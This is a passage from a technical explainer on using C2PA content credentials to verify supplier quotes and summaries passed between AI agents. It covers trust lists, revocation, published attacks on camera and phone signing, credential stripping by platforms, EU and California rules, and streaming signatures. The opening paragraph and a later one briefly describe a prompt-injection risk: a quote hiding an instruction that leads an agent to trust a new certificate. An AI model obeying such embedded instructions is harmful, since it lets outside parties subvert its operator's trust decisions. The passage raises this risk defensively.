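A company can also trust signers outside C2PA's list. C2PA recommends that validators let users add other lists, and it permits a private "address book" of individual signers whom the user trusts for some outside reason, such as a contract. If the company put supplier B's certificate there, the validator would accept it without consulting any authority, but supplier B couldn't use it to approve other certificates. The address book must start empty and change only at a user's request, and C2PA defines users here as humans. That rule would suit agents, because a quote could contain a hidden instruction to trust a new certificate, and a model with access to the address book might comply.

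### Expiry, revocation and time-stamps

If a manifest has a trusted time-stamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid on the attested date rather than today, and C2PA expects such signatures to remain checkable indefinitely. Since version 2.2, an update manifest can add a time-stamp later, so the company could protect an important quote by adding one shortly before the supplier's certificate expires.

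An issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the key. A validator can check for this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), by querying the issuer's server about that certificate. C2PA recommends that the claim generator make this query just before signing and attach the response to the manifest. If the manifest has no usable response, C2PA lets the validator query the server but doesn't require it, because the query can reveal which asset someone is checking. A validator that doesn't make the query records `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped` as information, not as a failure, and the manifest can still count as trusted.

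C2PA's security guidance presents time-stamps as a way to revoke only some of a signer's output. This works well when a key is stolen on a known date, because earlier signatures stay valid, but badly if the signing product was faulty from the start. Suppose supplier B's software signed false quotes for a month before anyone noticed. Under version 2.3, a time-stamped quote from that month stays valid unless the issuer backdates the revocation to before the quote. Even backdating might not help, since a validator may accept the response the software attached at the time, showing that the certificate had not been revoked, without checking for a later revocation.

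### The conformance program

Certificate authorities and makers of signing products or validators can apply to C2PA's conformance program. As the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains, applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the program's staff. The maker of a signing product must also describe how the product creates and stores keys, which other systems it relies on, and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and attack. C2PA adds accepted products to a public list, searchable through its Conformance Explorer.

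Signing products receive one of two assurance levels, which express how confident C2PA is that the claims a product signs reflect its "intended behavior". A product's design sets its maximum level, and an individual copy may have a lower one. The level appears in the signing certificate, so a buyer's software could require level 2. In September 2025, Google's Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel Camera app had reached level 2, and that no mobile app outside Android could do so at the time.

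C2PA tells the public that an administering authority vets these products, but the vetting appears to consist mainly of reading what applicants submit. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), the first phase used self-assertion because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. In April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* still described compliance as largely self-reported, with no examination of a product's functions or source code. It also found that the program set no security requirements for validators, although a buyer depends on the validator as much as on the signer.

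Before the program existed, validators used an interim trust list. C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026, and certificates already on it work until they expire. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's page on trust lists, the public Verify site kept using the interim list after the freeze. A new product with a certificate only from the official list could therefore appear as trusted in one validator and unknown in another.

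### The April 2026 security analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Enis Golaszewski and ten colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance program. They measured the system against five goals. The first two are C2PA's own, and the researchers added the other three as essential for any provenance system:

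- **Claim integrity:** validators can detect tampering with the manifest.
- **Weak file integrity:** validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
- **Time-stamp agreement:** the claim generator and the validator agree on the time-stamp.
- **Validator consistency:** validators with the same version of the standard and the same trust lists reach the same result.
- **Strong file integrity:** validators can detect a change anywhere in the file.

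*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* used CPSA, the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, for its formal analysis. A researcher gives CPSA a description of a protocol's messages and states which keys are secret. The program assumes an attacker who can intercept, replay and recombine messages but can't break the cryptography. It then searches for every essentially different way in which a run of the protocol could have produced what one participant saw. In this case, CPSA found that the two sides could hold different values for the time-stamp, so the protocol doesn't guarantee that they agree on it.

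The researchers concluded that C2PA meets none of the five goals. Two of these are goals C2PA set for itself, and the argument that it fails them rests mainly on revocation. An attacker with a compromised key can alter a quote, sign it again and pass any validator that doesn't check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. While the key stays secret, the signature and hash still protect what they cover. C2PA didn't promise to meet the other three goals, so those failures are criticisms of its design, but a buyer would probably assume that it meets all five.

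#### Replaceable time-stamps

A time-stamp covers the signature, but the signed data does not refer to the time-stamp, so an attacker can replace the time-stamp without changing the signature. Researchers did this with an image, and validators displayed the altered date without warning.

An honest time-stamp authority attests only to the current time, so the attacker could make a record look newer but not older. If supplier B's price of 88.50 euros applied only in March, an attacker could make the old quote look current by adding a December time-stamp, as long as the signing certificate was still valid. A time-stamp from after the certificate expired would cause validators to reject a genuine quote. Backdating would require a dishonest authority or a stolen time-stamp key, and C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a time-stamp authority's certificate has been revoked.

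The researchers propose putting time-stamped evidence in a signed assertion. Supplier B can also protect itself more simply by writing the offer's start and end dates into the quote, where the hard binding covers them.

#### Altered locations and expired signatures

Google's Pixel 10 Pro placed a photograph's GPS location in an exclusion range, the part of a file that the hash skips. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA does not guarantee the integrity of excluded bytes, but a person who sees a location next to a valid signature will naturally assume that the signature covers it. A model reading the same output might make the same assumption.

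Another image came from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* contrasts this with American rules that require people to keep election records for 22 months and some financial records for 25 months. A trusted time-stamp should prevent such failures, as long as validators still accept the authority that issued it. The host program should therefore require a time-stamp on the purchase memo.

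#### The Nikon Z6 III

The study's example of a revoked certificate involves Nikon's Z6 III camera. Nikon added C2PA support to the camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a problem on 4 September. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let it sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen.

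Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Horshack's images failed validation when someone forced the software to check for revocation, but the available tools didn't check by default, and Nikon didn't control that setting. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change the default and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

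The problem persisted into 2026. After the revocation, which the researchers date to November 2025, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on the AI image as valid. Another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation. If agents relied on validators that disagreed in this way, the research agent could accept a quote that the purchasing agent rejects, and neither would record a reason.

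#### Changes in versions 2.3 and 2.4

The researchers say the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, while version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. One likely improvement in version 2.3 lets a claim generator declare which version of the standard it follows. A program that checks an ingredient can also record the version and trust list it used. These fields are optional, but they seem to address the complaint that missing version numbers cause validators to disagree, and they would help an auditor find out why two agents reached different verdicts.

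Version 2.3 did not fix the two most serious weaknesses. The online revocation check (OCSP) is still optional, and the signed data still doesn't refer to the time-stamp. C2PA says the check is optional to protect privacy. It also forbids claim generators to use certificate revocation lists, which contain all the certificates an authority has revoked, because they can be large and slow to download. The researchers answer that these lists protect privacy better than OCSP does, since the issuer can't tell which certificate the person downloading the list wants to check.

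The online check poses less risk to a company buying chairs than to a reader looking at a sensitive photograph, because the company deals with a few suppliers, who already know it is considering their quotes. The company's host program could require the check for every large order and hold the order if the issuer's server didn't answer.

### Forged captures from Android phones

The Nikon flaw was a mistake in one camera's firmware. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026), security researcher David Buchanan reported a broader problem in phones. He produced an AI-generated image with a manifest that described it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app, the product with the highest assurance level. The image passed C2PA's checks. YouTube also labelled a video he uploaded "captured with a camera", although it hadn't come from one.

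The phone's secure chip protected the private key, but Buchanan didn't need to extract it. An attacker who controls the rest of the phone can use the chip to sign any data, and the signature will be genuine. Android has a mechanism for proving to Google's servers that nobody has tampered with a phone, but it doesn't reliably detect this kind of takeover. Software updates can fix some of the vulnerabilities. Buchanan argues that they can't realistically fix the ones in existing hardware, although an update did stop an early version of the attack on one Samsung phone.

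Buchanan reported the weaknesses at least 90 days before publishing. Within hours of publication, Google appeared to have removed the label from the video, but other forgeries could still carry equally good signatures. A level 2 signature is therefore weak evidence that an image is authentic if somebody with the skill and motive to take over a phone might have forged it. People are most likely to rely on signatures in disputes that might involve such a person. The result doesn't show that most signed photographs are false.

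Apple has chosen a different design for the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's cloud service then develops the picture and adds the company's signature. Signing at the sensor leaves less software that could alter the data before it is signed. However, developers pointed out that someone could still photograph an image on a screen, and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

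Supplier B could follow the same principle by having its price database sign each quote before any agent handles it. A faulty agent could then misreport the price but couldn't produce a signed quote to match. The signature wouldn't reveal a false price entered in the database, just as a camera's signature wouldn't reveal that a photo was taken of a screen.

### What a trust list for agents would certify

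A camera's "intended behavior" is simply to sign what its sensor captured. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, and its owner can quickly change any of them without changing the program that signs. A trust list for agents could cover host programs, the companies that operate them, or individual agents, and a "trusted" verdict would mean something different in each case.

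Listing host programs would stay closest to C2PA's current practice. An examiner could test whether a program logs tool calls correctly, keeps the signing key away from the model and records the model's own statements separately. If the research agent's summary came from a listed program, the program's record of events would probably be accurate, but the summary itself might not be, so the miscopied price of 85.80 would still get past the purchasing agent.

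This kind of listing is also weaker between companies than within one. Buchanan had to take over a phone to misuse its key, but a supplier that runs a host program on its own server already controls the machine and could modify the program or feed it false data. A buyer would need evidence from the server's hardware that an unmodified copy was running, and the Android result shows how much such evidence can miss.

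If the list covered operating companies instead, an authority would check that supplier B is a real business and that the key belongs to it. The buyer would then know from the verdict who is answerable for the price, which matters more for an order than how supplier B arrived at it. The buyer can hold supplier B to a signed offer whether a clerk, a database or a model produced the figure. C2PA's own list no longer serves this purpose, but the buyer could use another list, the private address book or an identity assertion, in which an organisation signs for an asset with its own credential.

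Listing each agent would, in principle, give the recipient the most information. A certificate could cover one combination of model, instructions and tools, so the purchasing agent would know exactly which configuration wrote the summary. But every change would require a new certificate. A company that revised the instructions of 30 agents every week would need 30 × 52 = 1,560 certificates a year. Testing every configuration would be slow and expensive, and a certificate issued without testing would provide little more information than a hash of the instructions. Even an approved agent might answer the same question differently tomorrow, or obey an instruction hidden in a quote.

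| What the list covers | What "trusted" would tell the purchasing agent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Host program | A program that met the list's requirements recorded the events | Whether the model's work is correct, and whether the operator tampered with the program |
| Operating company | A known business is answerable for the content | How the business produced it |
| Individual agent | An approved combination of model, instructions and tools wrote it | Whether the agent behaved this time as it did in testing |

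When buying the chairs, the company could use the first two. The purchasing agent's host program would accept quotes only from suppliers in the address book, and summaries and memos only from the company's own host programs. The company could leave the third to assertions in the manifest, where each agent's details can change without a new certificate.

This arrangement would also make mistakes easier to contain. If a new set of instructions caused the research agent to miscopy prices, the company could block the hash of those instructions, which the manifest already records, and have its purchasing agent reject only the summaries written under them. Revoking the host program's certificate would cast doubt on the work of every agent that used it.

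## How often credentials are lost in practice

The purchasing agent can check supplier B's certificate only if the quote still has its manifest when it arrives. Most of the evidence on how often manifests survive concerns pictures and videos on social platforms and news sites. Reports on it often mix up four separate problems:

- Nobody made a manifest in the first place.
- A program or platform removed the manifest on the way, which is called stripping.
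- The manifest is present but fails validation, for example because the file has changed.
- The platform didn't label the content as AI-made, whether or not the file had a manifest.

A supplier that never signs its quotes needs signing software, while a program that strips manifests needs to be fixed. Figures about labels are the easiest to find, but they matter least to an agent, because its host program reads the file itself.

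### Manifests on news sites

The news standards body IPTC runs a crawler called Metawatch that looks for manifests in images on websites, most of them news sites. By 1 July 2026 it had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. The share in May was 0.09%, but that was based on only four images with manifests, too few to establish a trend. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site, and without them the share falls to about 0.16%.

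The signers were OpenAI (six images), IPTC (four), Adobe (three) and Canva (two). None of them is a camera maker, although a photograph edited in Adobe's software could have a camera's manifest further back in its chain.

The crawl can't distinguish images that never had a manifest from images that lost one. A news photograph may pass through a camera, an agency, an editing program and a publishing system before the crawler downloads it, and any of them could have dropped the manifest.

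Two of the 15 manifests in the crawl failed validation, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the image's bytes had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes typically happen when a content delivery network, which keeps copies of a site's files close to its readers, recompresses the image. The failure rate was 13%, but one more failure would have raised it to 20%.

### Manifests after an upload

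A test of stripping has to start with a file that has a manifest. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video in October 2025 with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to read "Altered or synthetic content".

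The test used only one clip, so it can't give a general rate of loss. But eight identical results suggest that platforms routinely stripped credentials when processing videos.

A manifest can also be missing before the upload. In a quick test, The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Sora's download button saved a video with its manifest, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved it without one. The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers attached no manifest. Agents normally reach a model through its developer version, so an agent could receive an unsigned copy of a video that a person would receive signed.

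*Digital Provenance*, an overview by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that AI Identifiers ran a later test of nine major platforms in June 2026 and found three that accepted signed files automatically. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation procedures or older publishing systems that strip metadata. Three out of nine is not necessarily an improvement on the earlier test's none out of eight, because a platform can accept a signed file and still send viewers a copy without the manifest.

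### Labels that viewers see

Indicator, a publication about online deception, has twice audited how platforms label AI-generated content. In October 2025 it reported on 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

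For the March 2026 audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved since October.

In a commentary on the March audit, IPTC traced many of the failures to mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google declared AI origin in a manifest, but they used different versions of the C2PA standard. Meta put this declaration in an ordinary metadata field and, according to Indicator, didn't seem to add manifests to content from meta.ai. LinkedIn read manifests but not the ordinary field, so it labelled everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret Google's version of the manifest. If each company's tools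 supplied a third of the test items, each platform would have labelled two thirds, which matches the 67% Indicator measured.

Even when two companies' AI agents both support C2PA, every manifest that one company sends can be unusable to the other because their software expects different versions of the standard.

The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has expressed concern about reports that Meta applies the C2PA standard inconsistently, even to the output of its own tools. Its statement relies on those reports and isn't a separate measurement.

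A label also doesn't show that the manifest survived. Make Influence, a marketing site, explains that most large platforms read the manifest, use it to choose a label, and then strip it when they recompress the file. A platform could therefore label every AI video correctly without passing on any of the manifests.

Published policies are an even weaker guide to how often credentials are lost. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 40 social platforms and found that just over two thirds explicitly covered AI-generated content.

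| Study | What it measured | What it couldn't detect |
|---|---|---|
| IPTC's crawl | Manifests on published images, and failed validation | Whether the other images ever had a manifest |
| The Washington Post's upload | Stripping and labels, for one video | Rates for other kinds of file |
| June 2026 test, reported by Rubinlake | Whether platforms take in signed files | Whether viewers receive the manifest |
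| Indicator's two audits | Labels | Whether the manifest survived |
| Gao and colleagues | Published policies | Whether platforms follow them |

### Why platforms strip manifests

Platforms rarely deliver the exact file that a user uploaded. They make smaller copies for phones and slow connections, and the software that makes them often leaves out the old metadata. If the platform copied the old manifest across, the new bytes wouldn't match its hard binding, and viewers would see a validation failure on a genuine picture. To preserve the history, the platform would have to sign a new manifest for each copy and record the upload as its parent, which is much harder than dropping the manifest.

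The manifest's size adds a smaller cost, because the platform would pay to send the extra data each time someone viewed the image. A 4 kB manifest makes almost no difference to a 5 MB photograph, but it would add 40% to a 10 kB thumbnail.

Privacy is a better reason to strip metadata. The World Privacy Forum points out that manifests can include a picture's exact location and details about its creator. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software, which supports C2PA, asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A platform that strips all metadata could protect her. Redaction would be more precise, but somebody has to decide what to remove from each file.

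Platforms also gain little from preserving manifests. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at UC Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Quinn's view is convincing for labels, since a platform that already reads one metadata field can be extended to read another. Preserving manifests through re-encoding takes more work, because the platform needs keys and a signing service.

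According to Make Influence, the research organisation RAND argued in June 2026 that C2PA's success depends on every step from capture to display following the standard. Tech Policy Press reports that participants in an event held that month found the standard hard to put into practice because it affects every step.

The company buying chairs is in a better position because it controls most of the hops in its own chain and pays for the mistake if the purchasing agent acts on a false quote.

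### Duties to mark and to preserve

Under Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, providers of generative AI must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make the content detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December (European Commission, 2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

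The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers who mark AI content don't need to keep a full provenance chain. The mark concerns how the content came about, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A legally sufficient mark on supplier B's quote could therefore show that AI wrote it but not that supplier B sent it.

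Preserving credentials is mostly voluntary. Under the guidelines, a platform that only passes on other people's content is not responsible for marking it under the Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to keep the marks, but a platform does not breach Article 50 by stripping a manifest.

In June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code for providers and deployers (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). The Commission and the European AI Board have accepted the code as a way to show compliance, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods.

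The guidelines allow a provider to use a single marking technique if it is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the Commission as having found no single technique that meets this standard, which would mean providers need several layers, such as metadata and a watermark. The upload tests support that reading because the manifest disappeared on every platform, which makes it hard to describe as robust.

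California addresses stripping more directly. Its AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio from August 2026. An amendment signed in October 2025 requires large online platforms to make information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available", The Washington Post reported. As enacted, the amendment also forbids them to knowingly strip provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. These platform duties begin in January 2027, so the tests above could not show their effect.

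### Content that only agents read

The European guidelines exclude output that passes only between machines without exposure to people, and they give agent-to-agent communication as an example. They also exclude an agent's actions, such as web requests, when people are not meant to perceive them.

For the chairs, Article 50(2) does not cover a quote from supplier B's price database, because no AI generated it. It does not cover the order, because that is an action, or the research agent's summary, as long as only other agents read it. If the company expects a manager to read the summary, it probably needs a mark, because the guidelines count AI-written summaries as new content, not routine editing. A summary that an auditor might open a year later is a borderline case.

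The purchase memo is more likely to fall within the rule, since a manager may have to approve it. The guidelines exempt some internal business documents, but only if the content is strictly technical, a limited group of professionals reads it, and the company keeps it inside the organisation. A recommendation to spend 17,700 euros may not be technical enough. If the company built the writing agent itself, it may also count as the provider. It could then rely on the mark added by its model's supplier, but it would still be responsible for compliance.

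A separate rule, Article 50(1), applies when an agent deals directly with people. If the purchasing agent wrote to a salesperson at supplier B, it would have to disclose that it was an AI and on whose behalf it was acting. Software calls between two agents don't trigger this duty.

California's rules are unlikely to apply to the purchase either, because the marking duty doesn't cover text and a private connection between two companies isn't a large online platform. If the company wants signed quotes with their manifests intact, it will have to require them in its contracts.

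### Where agent software can drop a manifest

None of the platform studies tested agent software, so their loss rates can't be applied to it. But the way this software works suggests several places where a manifest could be lost.

| Place | What continues | How the manifest gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Host program to model | The text of the quote | The host program puts only text in the prompt and discards the rest of the tool result |
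| Context compaction | A short summary of earlier messages | The summary keeps the price but omits the record's identifier |
| Proxy between agent and tool | A rebuilt message | The proxy copies only the fields it recognises |
| Message to the next agent | The visible content | The sender doesn't copy the metadata field |
| Reading a PDF | The extracted text | The host program deletes the file after extraction |
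| Helper agent | The final answer | The helper doesn't return its sources |

Passing only text to the model is sensible, since the model doesn't need the manifest. But the manifest is lost if the host program doesn't keep it elsewhere. The host program should store each manifest when the tool result arrives and add it as an ingredient of anything the agent produces from that result.

The loss of credentials through context compaction is harder to notice. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so during a long task the host program replaces older messages with a summary, which a model often writes. The summary might accurately record the quote as "Supplier B offers 88.50 euros", but the next agent couldn't tell from it that a signed record once existed. A short test of the system would miss this problem because compaction starts only when the conversation gets long.

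Proxies can lose credentials for the same reason social platforms do. A company may place a proxy between its agents and outside tools to check permissions or block malicious content. If the proxy reads each message and writes a new one, the new message may leave out fields that the proxy's developers didn't anticipate. A2A's metadata field has a related weakness. Its contents are free-form, so an agent that receives an unfamiliar entry has no general way to know whether to pass it on.

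The company can measure how often it loses credentials by sending signed test quotes through the whole chain and counting, after each hop, how many manifests are present and how many are valid. With 1,000 test quotes and a true survival rate of 90%, the measured rate would usually fall within two percentage points of the true one. Some tests should run long enough to trigger compaction.

### Survival over several hops

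Even a modest loss at each hop adds up. If a manifest survives each hop with probability *s*, and the hops are independent, the probability that it survives *n* hops is

P = s^n

At an assumed survival rate of 90% per hop, 59% of manifests survive five hops and 35% survive ten.

| Survival per hop | After 3 hops | After 5 hops | After 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
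| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The purchase has only three hops before the order, but the purchasing agent needs the manifests of all three quotes. Each quote travels separately to the research agent, and the manifests then travel together, first with the summary and then with the memo, for a total of five transfers. If each transfer had a 90% chance of preserving the manifests, the purchasing agent would receive the complete set 59% of the time. To keep 95% of manifests over ten hops, each hop would have to preserve about 99.5%.

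Independence is a rough assumption. Software usually either always forwards a field or always drops it, so one faulty proxy could remove every manifest that passes through it, and repairing it could restore them all. Losses may also be correlated across hops. If every hop used the same program, and 90% of manifests were in a format it preserved, 90% would survive ten hops, rather than the 35% expected if losses were independent.

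The arithmetic applies only to the quotes' manifests, not the memo's. If a quote loses its manifest at the first hop, the writing agent's host program can still sign the memo. The purchasing agent would then receive a memo with a valid manifest but an incomplete history, so a count of signed memos would overstate how often the full history survives.

### What a missing manifest tells the buyer

A missing manifest is evidence of forgery only to the extent that genuine content usually has one. Assume that forged quotes never have a valid manifest, and that a share *g* of genuine quotes arrive with theirs. The absence of a manifest then multiplies the odds of forgery by

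1/(1 − g)

The table shows the chance that a quote without a manifest is forged, assuming that one quote in 1,000 is forged overall. The first row uses the rate from IPTC's crawl, although that rate is for images.

| Genuine quotes that arrive with a manifest | Odds multiplied by | Chance that an unsigned quote is forged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 1.002 | 0.1% |
| 59% | 2.4 | 0.24% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |
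| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50% |

At the rate found on news sites, a buyer can infer practically nothing from a missing manifest. Treating it as suspicious would also harm honest people. Young and colleagues want platforms and toolmakers to agree on displays that don't discredit authentic media that lacks provenance. Arosha Bandara of the Open University told The Washington Post that the danger is a future in which people have to mistrust every photograph until someone authenticates it.

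If the purchasing agent rejects quotes with invalid manifests but accepts quotes with none, anyone who alters a quote has a reason to strip its manifest. If the agent requires a manifest, it will reject the stripped quote too.

*Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that AI systems should require pictures to be authenticated before acting on them, for instance in insurance claims. Ibrahim, an executive at Truepic, which sells image authentication, concedes that authentication will take time to become universal. Until then, a general requirement would exclude most genuine pictures.

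A closed group of agents can require manifests before everyone else does. The company could require them from its three suppliers once all three can sign quotes, every program in the chain preserves the manifests, and tests show that few genuine quotes arrive without one. It could first record missing manifests without rejecting any quotes, then fix the programs responsible, and then enforce the rule. A supplier that joined later would have to pass the same tests before the company accepted its quotes.

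Even then, an unsigned quote wouldn't prove fraud. If 99% of genuine quotes arrived signed, about ten in eleven unsigned ones would be genuine. The purchasing agent's host program should refuse to act on the quote and ask for another, which is much easier for a price than for a photograph of a past event. If 2% of genuine quotes lost their manifests at random, about 6% of orders with three quotes would need at least one repeat request. If the replacement also arrives unsigned, the cause may be a program that always strips manifests, and the host program should pass the order to a person.

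## Signing streams before they finish

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so the host program can pass text on before the answer is complete. If the research agent streamed its summary this way, the writing agent could start on the memo early. An ordinary manifest can't accompany the stream from the beginning because its hard binding contains a hash of the complete asset. The signature covers that hash, so the signer has to wait for the last byte.

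A Merkle tree doesn't remove this wait, because the signer has to hash the whole video to build one. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) points out that a broadcaster can't do that for a live interview, because nobody knows what the guest will say next.

Signing each part separately avoids the wait but goes against C2PA's advice to create manifests "as infrequently as possible". Creating fewer manifests saves signing work and makes validation easier. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata* (2024) argued that the secure hardware used to protect signing keys would probably be too slow for live video, and that the delivery servers closest to viewers weren't secure enough to do the signing.

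### Two methods for live video

Version 2.3 of the standard introduced two methods for signing live video. In both, the broadcaster signs each segment, typically one to ten seconds long, as soon as it is ready.

With per-segment manifests, every segment carries a full manifest, including a hash of the segment and a signature. The manifest also gives the stream's identifier, the segment's sequence number and the identifier of the previous segment's manifest. If segment 3 goes missing, segment 4 refers to a manifest that the player hasn't received, and the check fails. According to the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation*, the documentation for a validation library, the player of a viewer who joins late can check everything about the first segment it receives except its order, because it has no earlier segment to compare it with. It can check the order from the next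 segment on.

Session keys are short-lived key pairs. The broadcaster lists the public halves of one or more of them in a single manifest, in an opening segment that contains no video. Each later segment carries only a short record with the segment's hash, its sequence number and the identifiers of the manifest and the key. The broadcaster signs this record with the private half of a session key.

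In the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, the player first validates the opening manifest and confirms that its signer authorised the session keys. It then checks each segment's signature and hash, and reports a problem if the sequence number repeats, skips ahead, goes backwards or falls below the minimum set for that key. If a viewer joins late, the player needs the opening segment to verify later ones, but it can't tell whether the viewer missed a segment before joining.

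Session keys ease the hardware problem because the well-protected key signs only the opening manifest, and a faster, less protected session key signs the segments. Each session key has a limited lifetime, after which the broadcaster sends a new opening segment with fresh keys. Someone who stole a session key could forge segments only until it expired.

Session keys also save bandwidth. Ramos-Chávez, Raad and colleagues (2026) report in *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* that their prototype added 0.56% to the bandwidth, compared with about 5% in earlier work that put a manifest in every segment of low-bandwidth video. These figures don't measure delay, but frequent signing is at least feasible, since Streamplace, a live-video service, creates a manifest for every one-second segment.

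With either method, a receiver can detect a missing segment only when a later one arrives. If the stream stops after segment 25, the sequence numbers don't show whether the broadcast ended there or someone cut it off. This is rarely serious for a television viewer, but the last sentence of an agent's answer may change the meaning of the rest.

### A summary in 50 pieces

C2PA's live-video methods cover only the MP4 family of formats, according to IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), a trade-show session on extending them. The company would therefore need its own format for streamed text, but it could copy the session-key design.

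The research agent's host program would begin with a short message that identifies the task. The manifest's hard binding would cover this message, and the manifest would name the model, the instructions and a session key. It could list the three quotes as ingredients if the agent had already fetched them. A source that the model requested halfway through the answer would have to go in a later manifest, as would a statement that the list of actions was complete.

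Each piece of text would then arrive with a record like this one, shown in readable form:

```json
{
  "manifest": "summary-chairs-001",
  "sequence": 12,
  "hash": "...",
  "key": "session-7",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

If the summary arrives in 50 pieces and a manifest takes up 4 kB, putting a manifest on every piece would add 200 kB. One manifest and 50 records of 100 bytes each would add 4 kB + 5 kB, or 9 kB. A 100-byte binary record has just enough room for a common type of signature, which takes 64 bytes, and the hash, which takes 32, with four bytes left for everything else. At 200 bytes per record, the total would be 14 kB.

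Even 9 kB is a lot for a 1 kB summary. One second of video at 1.5 megabits per second is about 190 kB, so a short record adds little to it, but each piece of the summary would be only about 20 bytes. The host program could sign groups of ten pieces instead, which would require five records and reduce the total to 4.5 kB, nearly all of it the manifest. The writing agent would then have to wait for each group to finish before checking it.

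A third option is to sign once, at the end, over a chain of hashes. The sender and receiver both update the chain as each piece arrives:

c₀ = H(request)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ pieceᵢ))

H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. Each value depends on all the pieces so far and on their order. After piece 50, the host program signs c₅₀ and the number of pieces, and the receiver compares the signed value with its own. The individual pieces need no records, so this adds about 4 kB if the final signature comes in a full manifest.

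| | Manifest on every piece | Session keys | One signature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added data | 200 kB | 9 kB | About 4 kB |
| Verified after piece 1 | Piece 1 | Piece 1 | Nothing |
| Piece 26 is lost and piece 27 arrives | Gap detected | Gap detected | Gap not proved until the end |
| The stream stops after piece 25 | 25 pieces verified, but more may be missing | 25 pieces verified, but more may be missing | Nothing verified |
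| A receiver joins at piece 30 | Can verify piece 30 | Can verify piece 30, given the opening manifest | Can verify pieces 30 to 50 at the end, given c₂₉ |
| Verified after piece 50 | All 50 pieces, but not that the answer is complete | All 50 pieces, but not that the answer is complete | The complete answer |

The late receiver in the last column can accept c₂₉ from anyone. If the value is false, the chain won't lead to the c₅₀ that the host program signed.

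The host program can combine these options. If it uses session keys and adds a signed closing record with the number of pieces, the writing agent can verify each piece on arrival and later confirm that it has them all. This would require only one more record.

### Published schemes for model output

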